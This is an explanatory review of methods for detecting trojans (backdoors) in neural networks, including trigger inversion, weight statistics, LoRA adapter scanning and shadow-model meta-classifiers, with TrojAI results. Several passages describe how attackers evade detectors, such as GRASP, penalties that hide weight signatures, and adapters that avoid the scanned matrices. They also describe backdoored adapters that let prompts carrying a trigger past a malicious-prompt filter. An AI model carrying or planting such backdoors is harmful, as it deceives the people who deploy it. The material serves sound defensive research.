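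Experiments by Wang and colleagues give this assumption some support. They ranked the neurons in the next-to-last layer by how strongly they responded to the trigger, and found that the trojan still worked with only the top 1% active. Removing the trojan was harder, and in the traffic-sign network it required disabling about 30% of the neurons in that layer. An attacker might be able to evade neuron-based search by training a trojan that needs many neurons to act together.

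Representation-based search examines the activity of a whole layer. If a layer has 500 neurons, each image produces 500 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 500-dimensional space. FeatureRE, another detector that Reese and colleagues describe, relies on the observation that trojan features form a hyperplane (the equivalent of a flat surface in a space with many dimensions) at right angles to the features of ordinary images. It searches for an input change that causes the wrong answer and produces features that fit this geometry.

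FeatureRE can handle triggers that change an image's style because a filter and a patch can fit the same description inside the network even when their pixels look completely different. It assumes that the trigger affects the layer consistently, whatever the image shows. Its reported detection accuracy is 93% across several image collections and attacks, though Reese and colleagues warn that methods of this type may not carry over well from one architecture to another.

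A third method, UNICORN, also uses a mask but learns a transformation of the image, for example from pixels into frequencies. A trigger that is spread over the whole picture may be a simple replacement in the transformed version. The triggers that UNICORN reconstructed had an average attack success rate of 95.6%. This figure doesn't measure how well UNICORN detects trojans, because a search may also find changes that work on clean models.

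### Connected patches and several candidates

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, kept the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but changed how to search for them. Their method, TopoTrigger, came from Stony Brook University and SRI International, which led one of the TrojAI teams. It looks for a change to the input that lowers the network's score for the correct class, whatever class the network predicts instead, so it does not try each target class in turn.

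This takes less computation, but the search may end at the nearest wrong class instead of the attacker's target. TopoTrigger therefore runs three times for each image, and a diversity term in the objective rewards candidates that differ from the earlier ones in position or pattern. On the fourth TrojAI round, the AUC was 0.85 with one candidate, 0.89 with two, and 0.92 with three.

A second term favours a mask that forms one connected patch. Without it, the search often produces small marks scattered across the image, which is typical of adversarial patterns. Hu and colleagues used persistent homology, a mathematical method for measuring how distinct the separate pieces of the mask are. A simple count of the pieces would not help because it does not change gradually and so has no useful gradient.

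The mask is like a landscape under water, with higher ground where its values are larger. As the water drains, each peak appears as an island, and two islands join when the water falls to the pass between them. If a mask has peaks of 0.9 and 0.6 with a pass at 0.2, the lower island appears at 0.6 and joins the higher one at 0.2, so its penalty is (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16. The search can reduce the penalty by lowering the second peak or raising the pass. The most prominent island has no penalty, and the patch can have any shape as long as it is connected. The penalty also cut the search from about 50 steps to about 30.

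A small neural network then uses the candidates to classify the model as trojaned or clean. Its inputs include how well each candidate changes the model's answer, how much of the image it covers, how widely it spreads in each direction, and how many pieces it has. The classifier learns from labelled models which combinations of these features suggest a trojan, so it does not need a fixed threshold for mask size.

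Hu and colleagues compared its AUC with those of earlier detectors on the models from four TrojAI image rounds:

| Round | Neural Cleanse | ABS | TopoTrigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2020 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| August 2020 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| December 2020 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| February 2021 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.92 |

Neural Cleanse did little better than chance here, although it had detected all six trojaned networks in its original paper. The comparison favours TopoTrigger because its classifier had trained on hundreds of labelled models from the same round, whereas Neural Cleanse needs none. But the programme's results show that inversion can work well on these populations. Reese and colleagues report that the Purdue team's inversion methods had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.92 in the same four rounds.

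TopoTrigger improved when Hu and colleagues trained its classifier on more models. On the February 2021 models, its AUC rose from 0.77 with 25 training models to 0.84 with 100, 0.90 with 400 and 0.92 with 800. Reese and colleagues report that accuracy rises 10% for every tenfold increase in training models, which matches the rise in AUC. This trend cannot continue for long, because another tenfold increase would take the AUC to 1.02, above its maximum of 1. Even with only 25 training models, TopoTrigger scored well above the older detectors.

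### Triggers that clean models also have

The Purdue team found many natural trojans in the August 2020 models, which were made before the testers introduced adversarial training. The team wrote a filter called Ex-Ray to check each trigger that another detector finds.

Reese and colleagues explain the idea with two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. Putting Brian's nose on a picture of Alex makes a network classify it as Brian, but this shows only that the network has learned the difference between them. Ex-Ray looks for the same kind of exchange inside the network. Using clean images of two classes, it finds the smallest set of neurons whose activity can be swapped between them so that each class is recognised as the other. It then does the same for images of the first class with and without the reconstructed trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, Ex-Ray treats the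 trigger as natural.

Adding the Ex-Ray filter improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. However, the filter could miss a real trojan if the attacker built the trigger from genuine features of the target class, such as Brian's nose, because the network would then use much the same neurons for the trojan as for its ordinary task.

Attackers can also make the search fail. Inversion works partly because an almost correct trigger often has some effect, so the search can improve on it. Researchers at Indiana University designed an attack called GRASP that changes how the model responds to inputs close to the triggered ones. According to Reese and colleagues, it evades gradient-based detection without making the trojan less effective.

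### Object detectors

The search takes even longer when a network has to find several objects in one picture. The detector has to consider which object is the victim, which class is the target, where to place the trigger and which of the network's many possible bounding boxes it should affect. Reese and colleagues say that existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average to examine one such network, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes.

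The Purdue team's ODSCAN selects a few pairs of source and target classes that seem most likely to be involved. It places a patch on or near an object of the source class and runs a few optimisation steps to push all the boxes towards the target class. It then continues with the boxes where the target class is gaining the most confidence. This reduced the time to a few hundred seconds per network.

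ODSCAN restricts the patch to a polygon but lets the search change its shape. The team argued that a trigger for an object detector usually has to be a physical patch, since an attacker can't easily put a filter over a whole street. The argument is reasonable, but the restriction also suits the TrojAI models, because the testers often used polygons as triggers.

Adversarial patches made it hard to tell whether a network had a trojan. Some worked on more than half of the images in clean networks, while many reconstructions of real triggers worked on only 50% to 70%. ODSCAN therefore also uses the network's confidence in the affected boxes. On 594 networks from two TrojAI rounds, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for detectors adapted from image classification.

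### Searching for words

A detector cannot adjust a word gradually, and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 900 million two-word triggers, too many to test one by one. The Purdue team's PICCOLO instead replaces the unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It rewrites the part of the model that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) so that gradients can pass through it. The search can then gradually shift probability towards words that cause the wrong answer.

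The number of words in the trigger is unknown, so PICCOLO tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely trigger words, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger. It checks how the model's internal summary of a sentence records a word's presence, and how much the final classification depends on that record. Some sensitivity is normal, since a clean sentiment classifier also reacts to words such as "awful". On 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, PICCOLO had an AUC of about 0.9.

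The search may also settle on a mixture of many words that is not itself a word. To address this, the same team's DBS gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A setting called the temperature controls how even the weights are. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights at a temperature of 5 are about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.2 they are about 0.993, 0.007 and almost zero, which is close to choosing the first token outright.

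If the temperature is low from the start, the search soon commits to a token and can get stuck on one that does not work well. If it stays high, the result may remain a mixture of tokens. DBS therefore starts with a broad search and narrows it by lowering the temperature. Its largest lead in detection accuracy over each of four other methods ranged from 12 to 43 percentage points.

Inversion can also work when few labelled models are available for training. The Purdue team's AUC for sentiment classifiers was 0.94 in both March and April 2021, although the April training set was much smaller. The Indiana team also used inversion, and its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.79. The smaller training set may not be the only cause, because the test models had changed too. For large language models, the Purdue team later searched for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger.

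### When the trigger needs a picture and a word

Some models answer questions about pictures, and an attacker can split the trigger between the picture and the question. The trojan then activates only if the picture contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word. A detector that searches one input at a time will miss this trigger, because neither half has the full effect alone.

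Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, searched for both halves of the trigger together. This was difficult because the models first pass the picture through a separate object detector, which selects 36 boxes and describes each with a list of numbers called features. If the search starts with a random patch, the object detector may not select a box that contains it. Even when the team forced it to select one, the features kept too little information about the patch to give a useful gradient.

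TIJO therefore searches for a change to the features instead of the pixels, and adds it to all 36 boxes. Adding it to only the top box reduced the AUC from 0.92 to 0.72. This approach assumes that the object detector itself is clean and that the trojan is in the part of the model that combines the features with the question.

To find the trigger word, TIJO uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which replacement token would lower the loss most. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in the model. Suppose the current token's embedding is (0, 0) and the gradient is (−2, 1). Switching to a token at (1, 0) should lower the loss by about 2, and switching to one at (0, 1) should raise it by about 1, so TIJO chooses the first. It updates both the token and the image features at each step, repeats the search for every possible answer, and keeps the lowest loss it finds.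 A simple classifier then uses this loss to predict whether the model has a trojan.

On models with split triggers, TIJO had an AUC of 0.92. The best earlier method, a form of weight analysis, scored 0.60. Earlier inversion methods that searched only the picture or only the question scored between 0.48 and 0.50, no better than guessing. The 0.92 comes from cross-validation on a public set of 320 models, with the classifier trained on some of the models and tested on the others, not from a sequestered test.

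Sur and colleagues also judged each model by how often the reconstructed trigger changed its answer. This gave an AUC of only 0.53, because the search could find feature changes that altered clean models' answers too. The loss distinguished trojaned models from clean ones much better, but some clean models also had losses close to zero. The team attributed these low losses to natural trojans, which were more common in three of the ten model architectures.

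## What can a model's weights reveal without running it?

Unlike trigger inversion, weight analysis needs no clean images and no guess about the trigger's shape, and it can take seconds instead of hours. But a single weight has no obvious meaning, so the detector needs either a theory of which weights a trojan changes or a set of labelled models to learn from.

### The weights that lead to the target class

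The simplest method examines only the network's final layer. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn the picture into a list of numbers called features, and the final layer has one row of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies each feature by the matching weight in that class's row and adds the results. It then outputs the class with the highest score.

A universal trigger should raise the average weight in the target class's row, according to Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*. Their argument follows from how training works. When the network trains on an image with features *z*, the row for class *i* changes by

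η(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)*z*.

Here η is the step size, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the image's label is *i* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the probability the network gave to class *i*. In most image classifiers, the last step before the final layer replaces negative features with zero, so *z* is never negative. An image labelled *i* can therefore only raise the weights in row *i*, and an image with any other label can only lower them.

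Suppose a stop sign produces a feature of 1, the network gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.2, and the learning rate η is 0.1. Training on the image with its correct label changes that feature's weight in the speed-limit row by 0.1 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.02. If the image instead carries a trigger and the label "speed limit", the weight changes by 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.08, assuming the trigger barely changes the feature or the probability. With a universal trigger, images of every class can raise weights in the speed-limit row, while in a clean network only real speed-limit signs do.

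To find a row that stands out, Fields and colleagues used Dixon's Q-test, a statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample. It divides the gap between the largest value and the next largest by the range of all the values. Suppose a network has six classes and its row sums are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 2.6. The gap is 1.2 and the range is 1.6, so Q = 0.75. The standard table for the test gives a critical value of 0.625 for six numbers at 95% confidence, so the last class is an outlier and probably the target. (Fields and colleagues used row averages, which give the same Q because the rows are equally long.)

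The test checks for only one outlier. If a second trigger had raised the fifth sum from 1.4 to 2.5, the gap would be 0.1 and Q would fall to 0.06, even though the network would have two trojans.

Fields and colleagues tried the test on 174 trojaned and 502 clean models from TrojAI's August 2020 round. With a threshold of 0.38, it caught 98% of the models with polygon triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. They chose that threshold using the same models' scores, so results might be slightly worse on new models. For colour filters, at a false positive rate of 9%, the test missed 2% of trojaned models according to the paper's text but 16% according to its table. The table looks more plausible, since the text also describes many filter models with low values of Q.

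These results apply only to universal triggers. About a third of the round's 552 trojaned training models should have had one, and the 174 models are probably that third. A trigger with a single source class adds only that class's features to the target's row, so by the same argument it should leave a fainter mark.

The signature can also fail on a universal trigger. In an age-recognition network, the trojan raised the target row's average, but that row had started unusually low and still did not stand out after the increase. Seeing the change would have required a clean copy of the network for comparison.

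Fields and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could hide this signature. They trained traffic-sign networks with an extra penalty on the gap between the target row's average and the average of all the final weights. The penalty hid the signature and only slightly reduced clean accuracy (from 97.6% to 95.8%) and the attack success rate (from 99.1% to 98.3%). It also created a new unusual pattern, in which many weights in the target row had moved to the same slightly negative value, but a detector would have to be designed to check for it.

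The average weight is an unreliable sign even when the attacker doesn't try to hide it. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the signature in a handful of trojaned networks with different architectures and triggers, and found that in some of them the target row's average was not raised. In one network, training had instead increased the target class's bias, a constant that the final layer adds to that class's score. If the trigger changes the features only slightly, larger weights have little effect, and training can favour the target class more easily by raising its bias or adjusting a few selected weights.

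Yu and colleagues therefore built a detector, DFBScanner, that combines many measurements of each row and its bias. It compares the resulting scores with those expected from clean models. On a collection with more than 5,000 trojaned image classifiers and 20 types of trigger, it caught 97.17% of the trojaned models and flagged 0.95% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. The collection includes trojans that send every class to a different target, which the original argument does not cover.

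### Statistics from every layer

A trojan also changes the earlier layers, but there is no comparably simple account of how. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trojaned networks have larger weights, as one might expect because they must react strongly to a small trigger. On image classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round, the overall size of the weights was useless for detection, with an accuracy of 50%. A classifier trained on the size of each layer's weights judged 64% of new models correctly, though nobody had a good explanation for why these sizes held information about the trojan.

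The TrojAI team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) used many such measurements. Their pipeline, as Reese and colleagues describe it, computes the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the spread, and how lopsided or heavy-tailed the distribution is for each layer, or for each channel within a layer. It also computes several norms, which measure the overall size of a weight matrix, and the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions.

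Two weight matrices can have the same norm but different singular values. For example, a matrix with singular values of 3 and 1 and a matrix with two singular values of √5 (about 2.24) both have a Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, of √10. But the first matrix acts mostly in one direction, with its largest singular value making up 75% of the sum of its singular values, compared with 50% for the second. A trojan that adds one strong response to a network could change this share without changing the norm much.

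The pipeline then feeds all the measurements to a standard classifier, such as a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. As in TopoTrigger, the classifier learns from labelled models, so no one has to specify what a trojan looks like.

The ICSI team reached an AUC of 0.99 on both the first malware round, whose networks classified PDF files, and the second. On the third malware round, the AUC was only 0.72. The cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.693 of a detector that always outputs 0.5, so the pipeline must have assigned very high probabilities to some wrong answers. On the object-detection networks of February 2023, the AUC was 0.75. The whole evaluation of these networks took about 34 hours, compared with ten minutes for the first malware round, because the team extracted many more features and computed singular values for many layers.

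### Classifying the weights directly

Huster and colleagues, mostly at the research company Peraton Labs, left out the statistics and gave the weights themselves to a classifier. They asked whether a weighted sum of a model's weights could separate trojaned models from clean ones. The method works separately for each architecture, because corresponding weights must exist in every model:

1. Subtract the weights of a public reference model, if the models started from one.
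2. Divide the numbers in each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) by their standard deviation.
3. Keep the 25 tensors that best separate the labelled models, then flatten them into one long list.
4. Keep the 1,000 most informative weights in the list.
5. Fit a logistic regression to these weights.

Logistic regression multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant to get a total *s*, and turns *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose its only input is the change in one weight during fine-tuning, with a coefficient of 200 and a constant of −3.2. For a clean model whose weight changed by 0.002, *s* is −2.8 and the probability of a trojan is about 6%. For a trojaned model whose weight changed by 0.030, *s* is 2.8 and the probability is about 94%.

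Subtracting the reference model helps because the method then rescales what fine-tuning changed rather than the much larger original weights. The subtraction alone does not make the models easier to separate, since it moves every model by the same amount. On a round of question-answering models, leaving out the reference lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.90.

Huster and colleagues chose the 1,000 weights by testing each weight alone as a detector and keeping those with an AUC furthest from 0.5. This method can easily select weights that separate the training models only by chance. With 50 trojaned and 50 clean models, ten million uninformative weights would include roughly ten with an AUC above 0.78 or below 0.22. With fewer models, chance would produce AUCs even further from 0.5. Huster and colleagues found that the method generally needs about 50 training models, and it performed poorly on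 a text round that had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture.

The table compares the linear method's AUCs with those of the ICSI pipeline and the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues found on TrojAI's leaderboard.

| Round | ICSI statistics | Linear classification | Best competing entry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Object detection, 2022 | not given | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | not given | 0.99 | 0.96 |
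| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Agents in LavaWorld, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Agents in LavaWorld, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Huster's team used the same method in every round, while the competing teams generally tailored their detectors to each one. That makes its results more impressive, but the method failed completely on the object detectors of February 2023, where the seven versions the team tried scored between 0.51 and 0.56.

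According to Huster and colleagues, the training and test models in that round had different distributions and different triggers. The classifier had learned which weights separated the training models, and those weights were almost useless for classifying the test models. The only entry above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion, which runs a new search on each model. The ICSI pipeline scored 0.75 on the same round, which suggests that broad statistics remain somewhat more useful than individual weights after such a change, though one round is weak evidence.

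### Putting the weights in order

Linear classification assumes that each position in the list of weights means the same thing in every model. For models trained from scratch, this is usually false. A tiny network might have one input and two hidden units, which do the calculations between input and output. Unit A multiplies the input by 2, and unit B multiplies it by 5. The network then multiplies A's result by 3 and B's by −1, and adds them to get the output. An input of 1 gives 3 × 2 − 1 × 5 = 1.

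Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's behaviour, but it reorders the weights. For example, the incoming weights might change from (2, 5) to (5, 2), and the outgoing weights from (3, −1) to (−1, 3). Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of them. A classifier that uses the first weight in the list is therefore using a different unit's weight in each model.

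Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the numbers in each tensor from smallest to largest. Both versions of the tiny network then give (2, 5) and (−1, 3). But sorting also discards the information about which weights are connected. Suppose another network has one unit with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight −1, and a second with incoming weight 5 and outgoing weight 3. It outputs −2 + 15 = 13 for the same input, but its sorted weights are identical to those of the first network.

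Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how the models were made. The 2022 challenge models had started from random weights, whereas those from TrojAI's September 2022 round had started from public models:

| Models | Starting point | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Small network, handwritten digits | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, ten kinds of object | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
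| ResNet, 100 kinds of object | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, TrojAI | Public model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, TrojAI | Public model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, TrojAI | Public model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

In models trained from scratch, a weight's position is mostly noise, and sorting the weights removes it, which makes differences in their values easier for the classifier to detect. In models fine-tuned from a common original, the units have mostly kept their places, so a weight's position indicates which part of the network changed, and sorting discards that information. A good result with unsorted weights may therefore depend as much on the shared starting point as on the trojan.

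It is less certain that sorting can hurt detection than that it can help. On the leaderboard for the September 2022 round, the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99, which is hard to reconcile with the drop to 0.80 for ResNets. The evidence from the question-answering round is clearer, since sorting lowered the leaderboard AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

Sorting the weights also helped the detector recognise a trojan with an unfamiliar trigger. Huster's team trained 400 classifiers of clothing images from scratch, using a checkerboard trigger in some and a faint watermark in others. They then trained the detector on models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other. With sorted weights, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00, depending on the architecture and on which trigger was used for training. With unsorted weights, it was between 0.45 and 0.63. So the detector had learned something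 more general than the effect of one trigger on the weights. The models otherwise shared a task and training method, though, unlike the training and test models in February 2023.

SRI International's team took a more ambitious approach to the ordering problem. Instead of removing the order by sorting, they designed neural networks whose output cannot depend on it. A simple case is a function of three numbers that gives the same result in any order. Up to squares and products, such a function must have the form

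*a* + *b*Σ*x*ᵢ + *c*Σ*x*ᵢ² + *d*(Σ*x*ᵢ)²,

which has four coefficients to learn, instead of the 13 needed without the restriction. For a matrix of weights, the team allowed the rows and columns to change order independently, and stacked many such functions into a deep network. In principle the network could then discover its own measurements, including ones that no researcher had thought of.

Raw weights took so much memory that the team tried them only on the small PDF networks, where the AUC was 0.80. That was better than the 0.67 the method got from histograms of the weights on the same round, but the ICSI team's hand-picked statistics had reached 0.99. The histogram version scored 0.98 on the first LavaWorld round, 0.88 on the 2022 object detectors and 0.68 on the September 2022 image classifiers. Reese and colleagues suggest that the design may have ignored too much, because it also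 treated the order of the layers as irrelevant.

### Adapters for language models

Researchers have applied weight analysis to adapters, the small files of additional weights that LoRA and similar methods produce. People share these files in large numbers on Hugging Face. Adapters are well suited to weight analysis because they isolate what fine-tuning added and contain far fewer numbers to examine than a whole model.

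Sun, Cong and colleagues (*PEFTGuard*, 2024) assembled 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters and trained a classifier on their weights. The classifier was right about 99% of the time for adapters trained on classification tasks and 100% for those trained to generate text. They report that it also recognised trojans from attacks missing from its training set and withstood several attempts to disguise an adapter by adding noise or calculated changes to its weights.

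A much smaller set of measurements can give equally good results. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five numbers for each of four matrices from an adapter: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, how evenly the singular values are distributed, and how heavy-tailed the weights are. Linking a trigger to a fixed response is a simple task, so they expected a trojan to concentrate the adapter's changes in a few directions, as in the matrix with singular values of 3 and 1.

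For each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), a logistic regression trained on these 20 numbers from 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 trojaned test adapters. That is a strong result, but a detector that misses 6% of trojans would still catch 50 out of 50 about one time in twenty. The trojaned test adapters also had the same two triggers and range of poisoning rates as the training ones. In the main experiments, each adapter changed only four matrices in one layer, while ordinary adapters often change many layers.

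The most informative measurement differed by model family. For Llama it was how heavy-tailed the weights were, for Qwen the largest singular value's share, and for Gemma how even the singular values were. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found no pattern that marks a trojaned adapter in all three families, so a new family needs its own labelled adapters.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that a weight-based test can work on one model and do much worse on a larger one. Lelle trained adapters to recognise malicious prompts, and planted trojans in some of them that made them pass any prompt beginning with a particular reference to a technical standard. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, a statistic measuring how much the size of the changes varies between the adapter's matrices separated the trojaned adapters from the clean ones perfectly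 (an AUC of 1). For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, its AUC was 0.65, which is imprecise because the test included only four clean adapters, but is still well below 1. The random seed used in training affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did.

On a small Llama model, the same statistic scored 0.56, while the average size of the changes separated the adapters perfectly. But Lelle had only six adapters for that model and tried several statistics, so one of them could have separated the adapters perfectly by chance.

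Thresholds also failed to transfer between LoRA adapters of different rank, the setting that limits how many independent directions the weight changes can have. A threshold that worked at rank 16 caught none of the trojaned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. This is easy to fix, because the rank is in the adapter's settings file and a defender can set a separate threshold for each rank. Differences between base models are harder to handle, because the defender must find out which statistic to use as well as where to set the threshold.

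A detector may also examine the wrong matrices. Lelle replaced the activity of different parts of the network to find which ones the trojan depended on, and the feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers had the strongest effects. The 20-number detector uses only the attention matrices, which are separate from the feed-forward blocks. An attacker who knew this could train an adapter that doesn't change the attention matrices.

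### A score with no trigger to show

Nearly all these detectors need a population of models that the defender already knows to be clean or trojaned. This is practical for adapters, which are small and quick to train. For a large model with an unusual architecture, training 50 comparable models to check one would often take more resources than training a trustworthy replacement. The plain Q-test avoids this by using a published table, but it covers only one layer and one kind of trigger, and the natural spread of the row sums varies between architectures. Reese and colleagues recommend using labelled models to set the Q-test's threshold too.

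Even when a weight-based detector is right, it gives the buyer little to act on. It produces a number such as 0.94, whereas trigger inversion produces a patch or phrase that anyone can try on the model. The final-layer test also names a suspected target class, but a classifier trained on statistics from many layers doesn't show what the trojan does or what activates it. The supplier could attribute the result to an unusual training run, and the buyer would have no way to demonstrate the trojan. The buyer also couldn't retrain the model to ignore the trigger, as Neural Cleanse did with the triggers it reconstructed.

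For this reason Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis first, then using trigger inversion to check the ones it flags. This would suit a platform that receives thousands of models and can't spend hours on each. Trojans missed by the first screen would still get through, so the platform would have to set a low threshold for flagging models and accept many false alarms, which trigger inversion would then have to clear.

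## How can a detector learn from the behaviour of other models?

A detector can also run the suspect model and compare its answers with those of models the defender knows to be clean or trojaned. Like classifiers on raw weights, this approach needs labelled models to learn from, but it describes each model by its outputs, so the order of the hidden units doesn't matter. The simplest version also works when the supplier keeps the weights secret and only lets the buyer send queries.

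### Shadow models and probe inputs

The defender starts by training shadow models, which do the same task as the suspect model but exist only to serve as examples. Some are clean, and the others contain trojans that the defender has planted. A meta-classifier, which takes a description of a model and outputs "clean" or "trojaned", then learns from them:

1. Choose a few fixed inputs, called probe inputs.
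2. Run every shadow model on them and record the score it gives to each class.
3. Join each model's scores into one list. Ten probe inputs and ten classes give 100 numbers.
4. Train a classifier on the lists and their labels.
5. Run the suspect model on the same probe inputs and give its list to the classifier.

The probe inputs don't have to contain the attacker's trigger, because the method assumes that planting a trojan also changes the network's outputs for some other inputs, at least slightly. Ordinary photographs make poor probes because a trojaned network has learned to respond to them normally.

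Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, therefore optimised the probe inputs together with the classifier. For shadow models *f*₁ to *f*ₙ with labels *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, they looked for the classifier *h* and the probe images *z*₁ to *z*ₘ that minimise

Σᵢ loss(*h*(*f*ᵢ(*z*₁), …, *f*ᵢ(*z*ₘ)), *c*ᵢ),

plus a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the images smooth. Gradients can pass from the verdict back through the shadow models to every pixel of the probe images. Suppose clean models give a random image a "speed limit" probability of about 0.10 and trojaned ones give it 0.11. If brightening one patch raises the second number more than the first, the search brightens it, and after many steps the probabilities might be 0.10 and 0.45. Calculating the gradients requires the shadow models' weights, which the defender has. From the suspect model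 the defender needs only answers.

### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri's team called the optimised images litmus patterns. For each combination of image dataset and architecture, they trained between 1,000 and 2,000 classifiers. Half of these had a trojan that made them assign images from one source class to one target class when the trigger was present. The team made 20 small triggers by hand. They used ten in the models for training the detector and the other ten in the models for testing it, so the detector could not succeed by memorising triggers.

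They compared the patterns with images of random noise and with a version of Neural Cleanse that was given the trigger's size and searched every pair of classes. The table gives the AUCs.

| Models | Ten noise images | Neural Cleanse version | One litmus pattern | Ten litmus patterns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Ten kinds of object | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
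| Traffic signs, VGG-like networks | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-like networks | 0.58 | not given | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 200 kinds of object | 0.54 | not given | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The patterns were also much faster, taking about 20 milliseconds for a traffic-sign network, compared with about 30 minutes for the search.

On the digit classifiers, a single noise image gave an AUC of 0.94. The trojans in that population must have disturbed the networks' answers to almost any input, perhaps because the training data contained one poisoned image for every two clean ones. When the team reduced this to one in a hundred, the score for noise fell to almost 60%, while the score for five litmus patterns stayed above 95%.

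Kolouri and colleagues think that each pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers, so a trojaned network is likely to react to something in it. If so, the patterns should work less well on triggers unlike those used in training. Patterns trained on triggers of 7 × 7 pixels had an AUC of 0.83 on triggers of 5 × 5 pixels, and patterns trained on the 5 × 5 triggers had an AUC of 0.80 on the 7 × 7 ones. The same number of patterns scored 0.88 or more when the training and test sizes matched. So although the ten test triggers were new to the detector, they came from a narrow range of triggers.

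### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) drew its shadow trojans from a much wider range. Its method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), used 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models for each of five tasks: recognising digits, objects and spoken commands, telling homes from businesses by their electricity use, and judging film reviews. The defender had only 2% of the original training data, so the shadow models were much less accurate than the suspect models. In object recognition, the shadow models were right 39% of the time, compared with 61% for the suspect models.

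Each trojaned shadow model had its own randomly chosen trigger, target class and share of poisoned data, between 5% and 50%. For images, about four in five triggers were squares between 2 × 2 and 5 × 5 pixels, with random colours and positions. The others covered the whole image faintly, at 5% to 20% strength.

With ten optimised probe inputs, MNTD had an average AUC of 0.97 over nine combinations of task and attack. The lowest was 0.89, for film reviews. The probes for that task were optimised lists of numbers instead of words, fed in after the layer that turns words into numbers, which requires some access to the inside of the model. Replacing optimised probes with random ones lowered the AUC by up to 30 percentage points.

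Training all the shadow models for digits took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, after which MNTD took 2.6 milliseconds to check each suspect model. Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds per model but required no preparation, so MNTD saves time only when there are more than about 860 digit classifiers to check. A defender could shorten the preparation considerably, since Xu and colleagues also got good results with 256 shadow models.

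### When the attacker's trojans are different

The classifier learns to distinguish the defender's clean models from the defender's trojaned ones. If an attacker plants a different kind of trojan, what the classifier learned may be useless, as happened to linear weight classification on the object detectors of February 2023.

A detector can be trained only on clean models and flag any model that looks different, which avoids having to guess what the attacker did. Xu and colleagues tried this, with erratic results. The AUC was almost 1 for one attack on the electricity models, but 0.62 for small triggers on digits and no better than chance for faint ones. The classifier seems to need examples of trojans, so it matters how closely those examples must resemble the attacker's trojans.

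The team tested MNTD on several kinds of trojan that were absent from its training, and also trained shadow models on substitute data:

| What was new to the detector | AUC, digits | AUC, objects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing (small square triggers) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Trigger shape, such as a heart or a watermark | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Each class sent to a different target | 1.00 | 0.99 |
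| Trojan added by retraining a finished model | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trojan that appears only after the buyer fine-tunes the model | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Shadow models trained on another image collection | 0.99 | 0.83 |

Most of the unfamiliar trojans were no harder to find than the familiar ones. This is good evidence that the classifier had learned more than the appearance of particular triggers.

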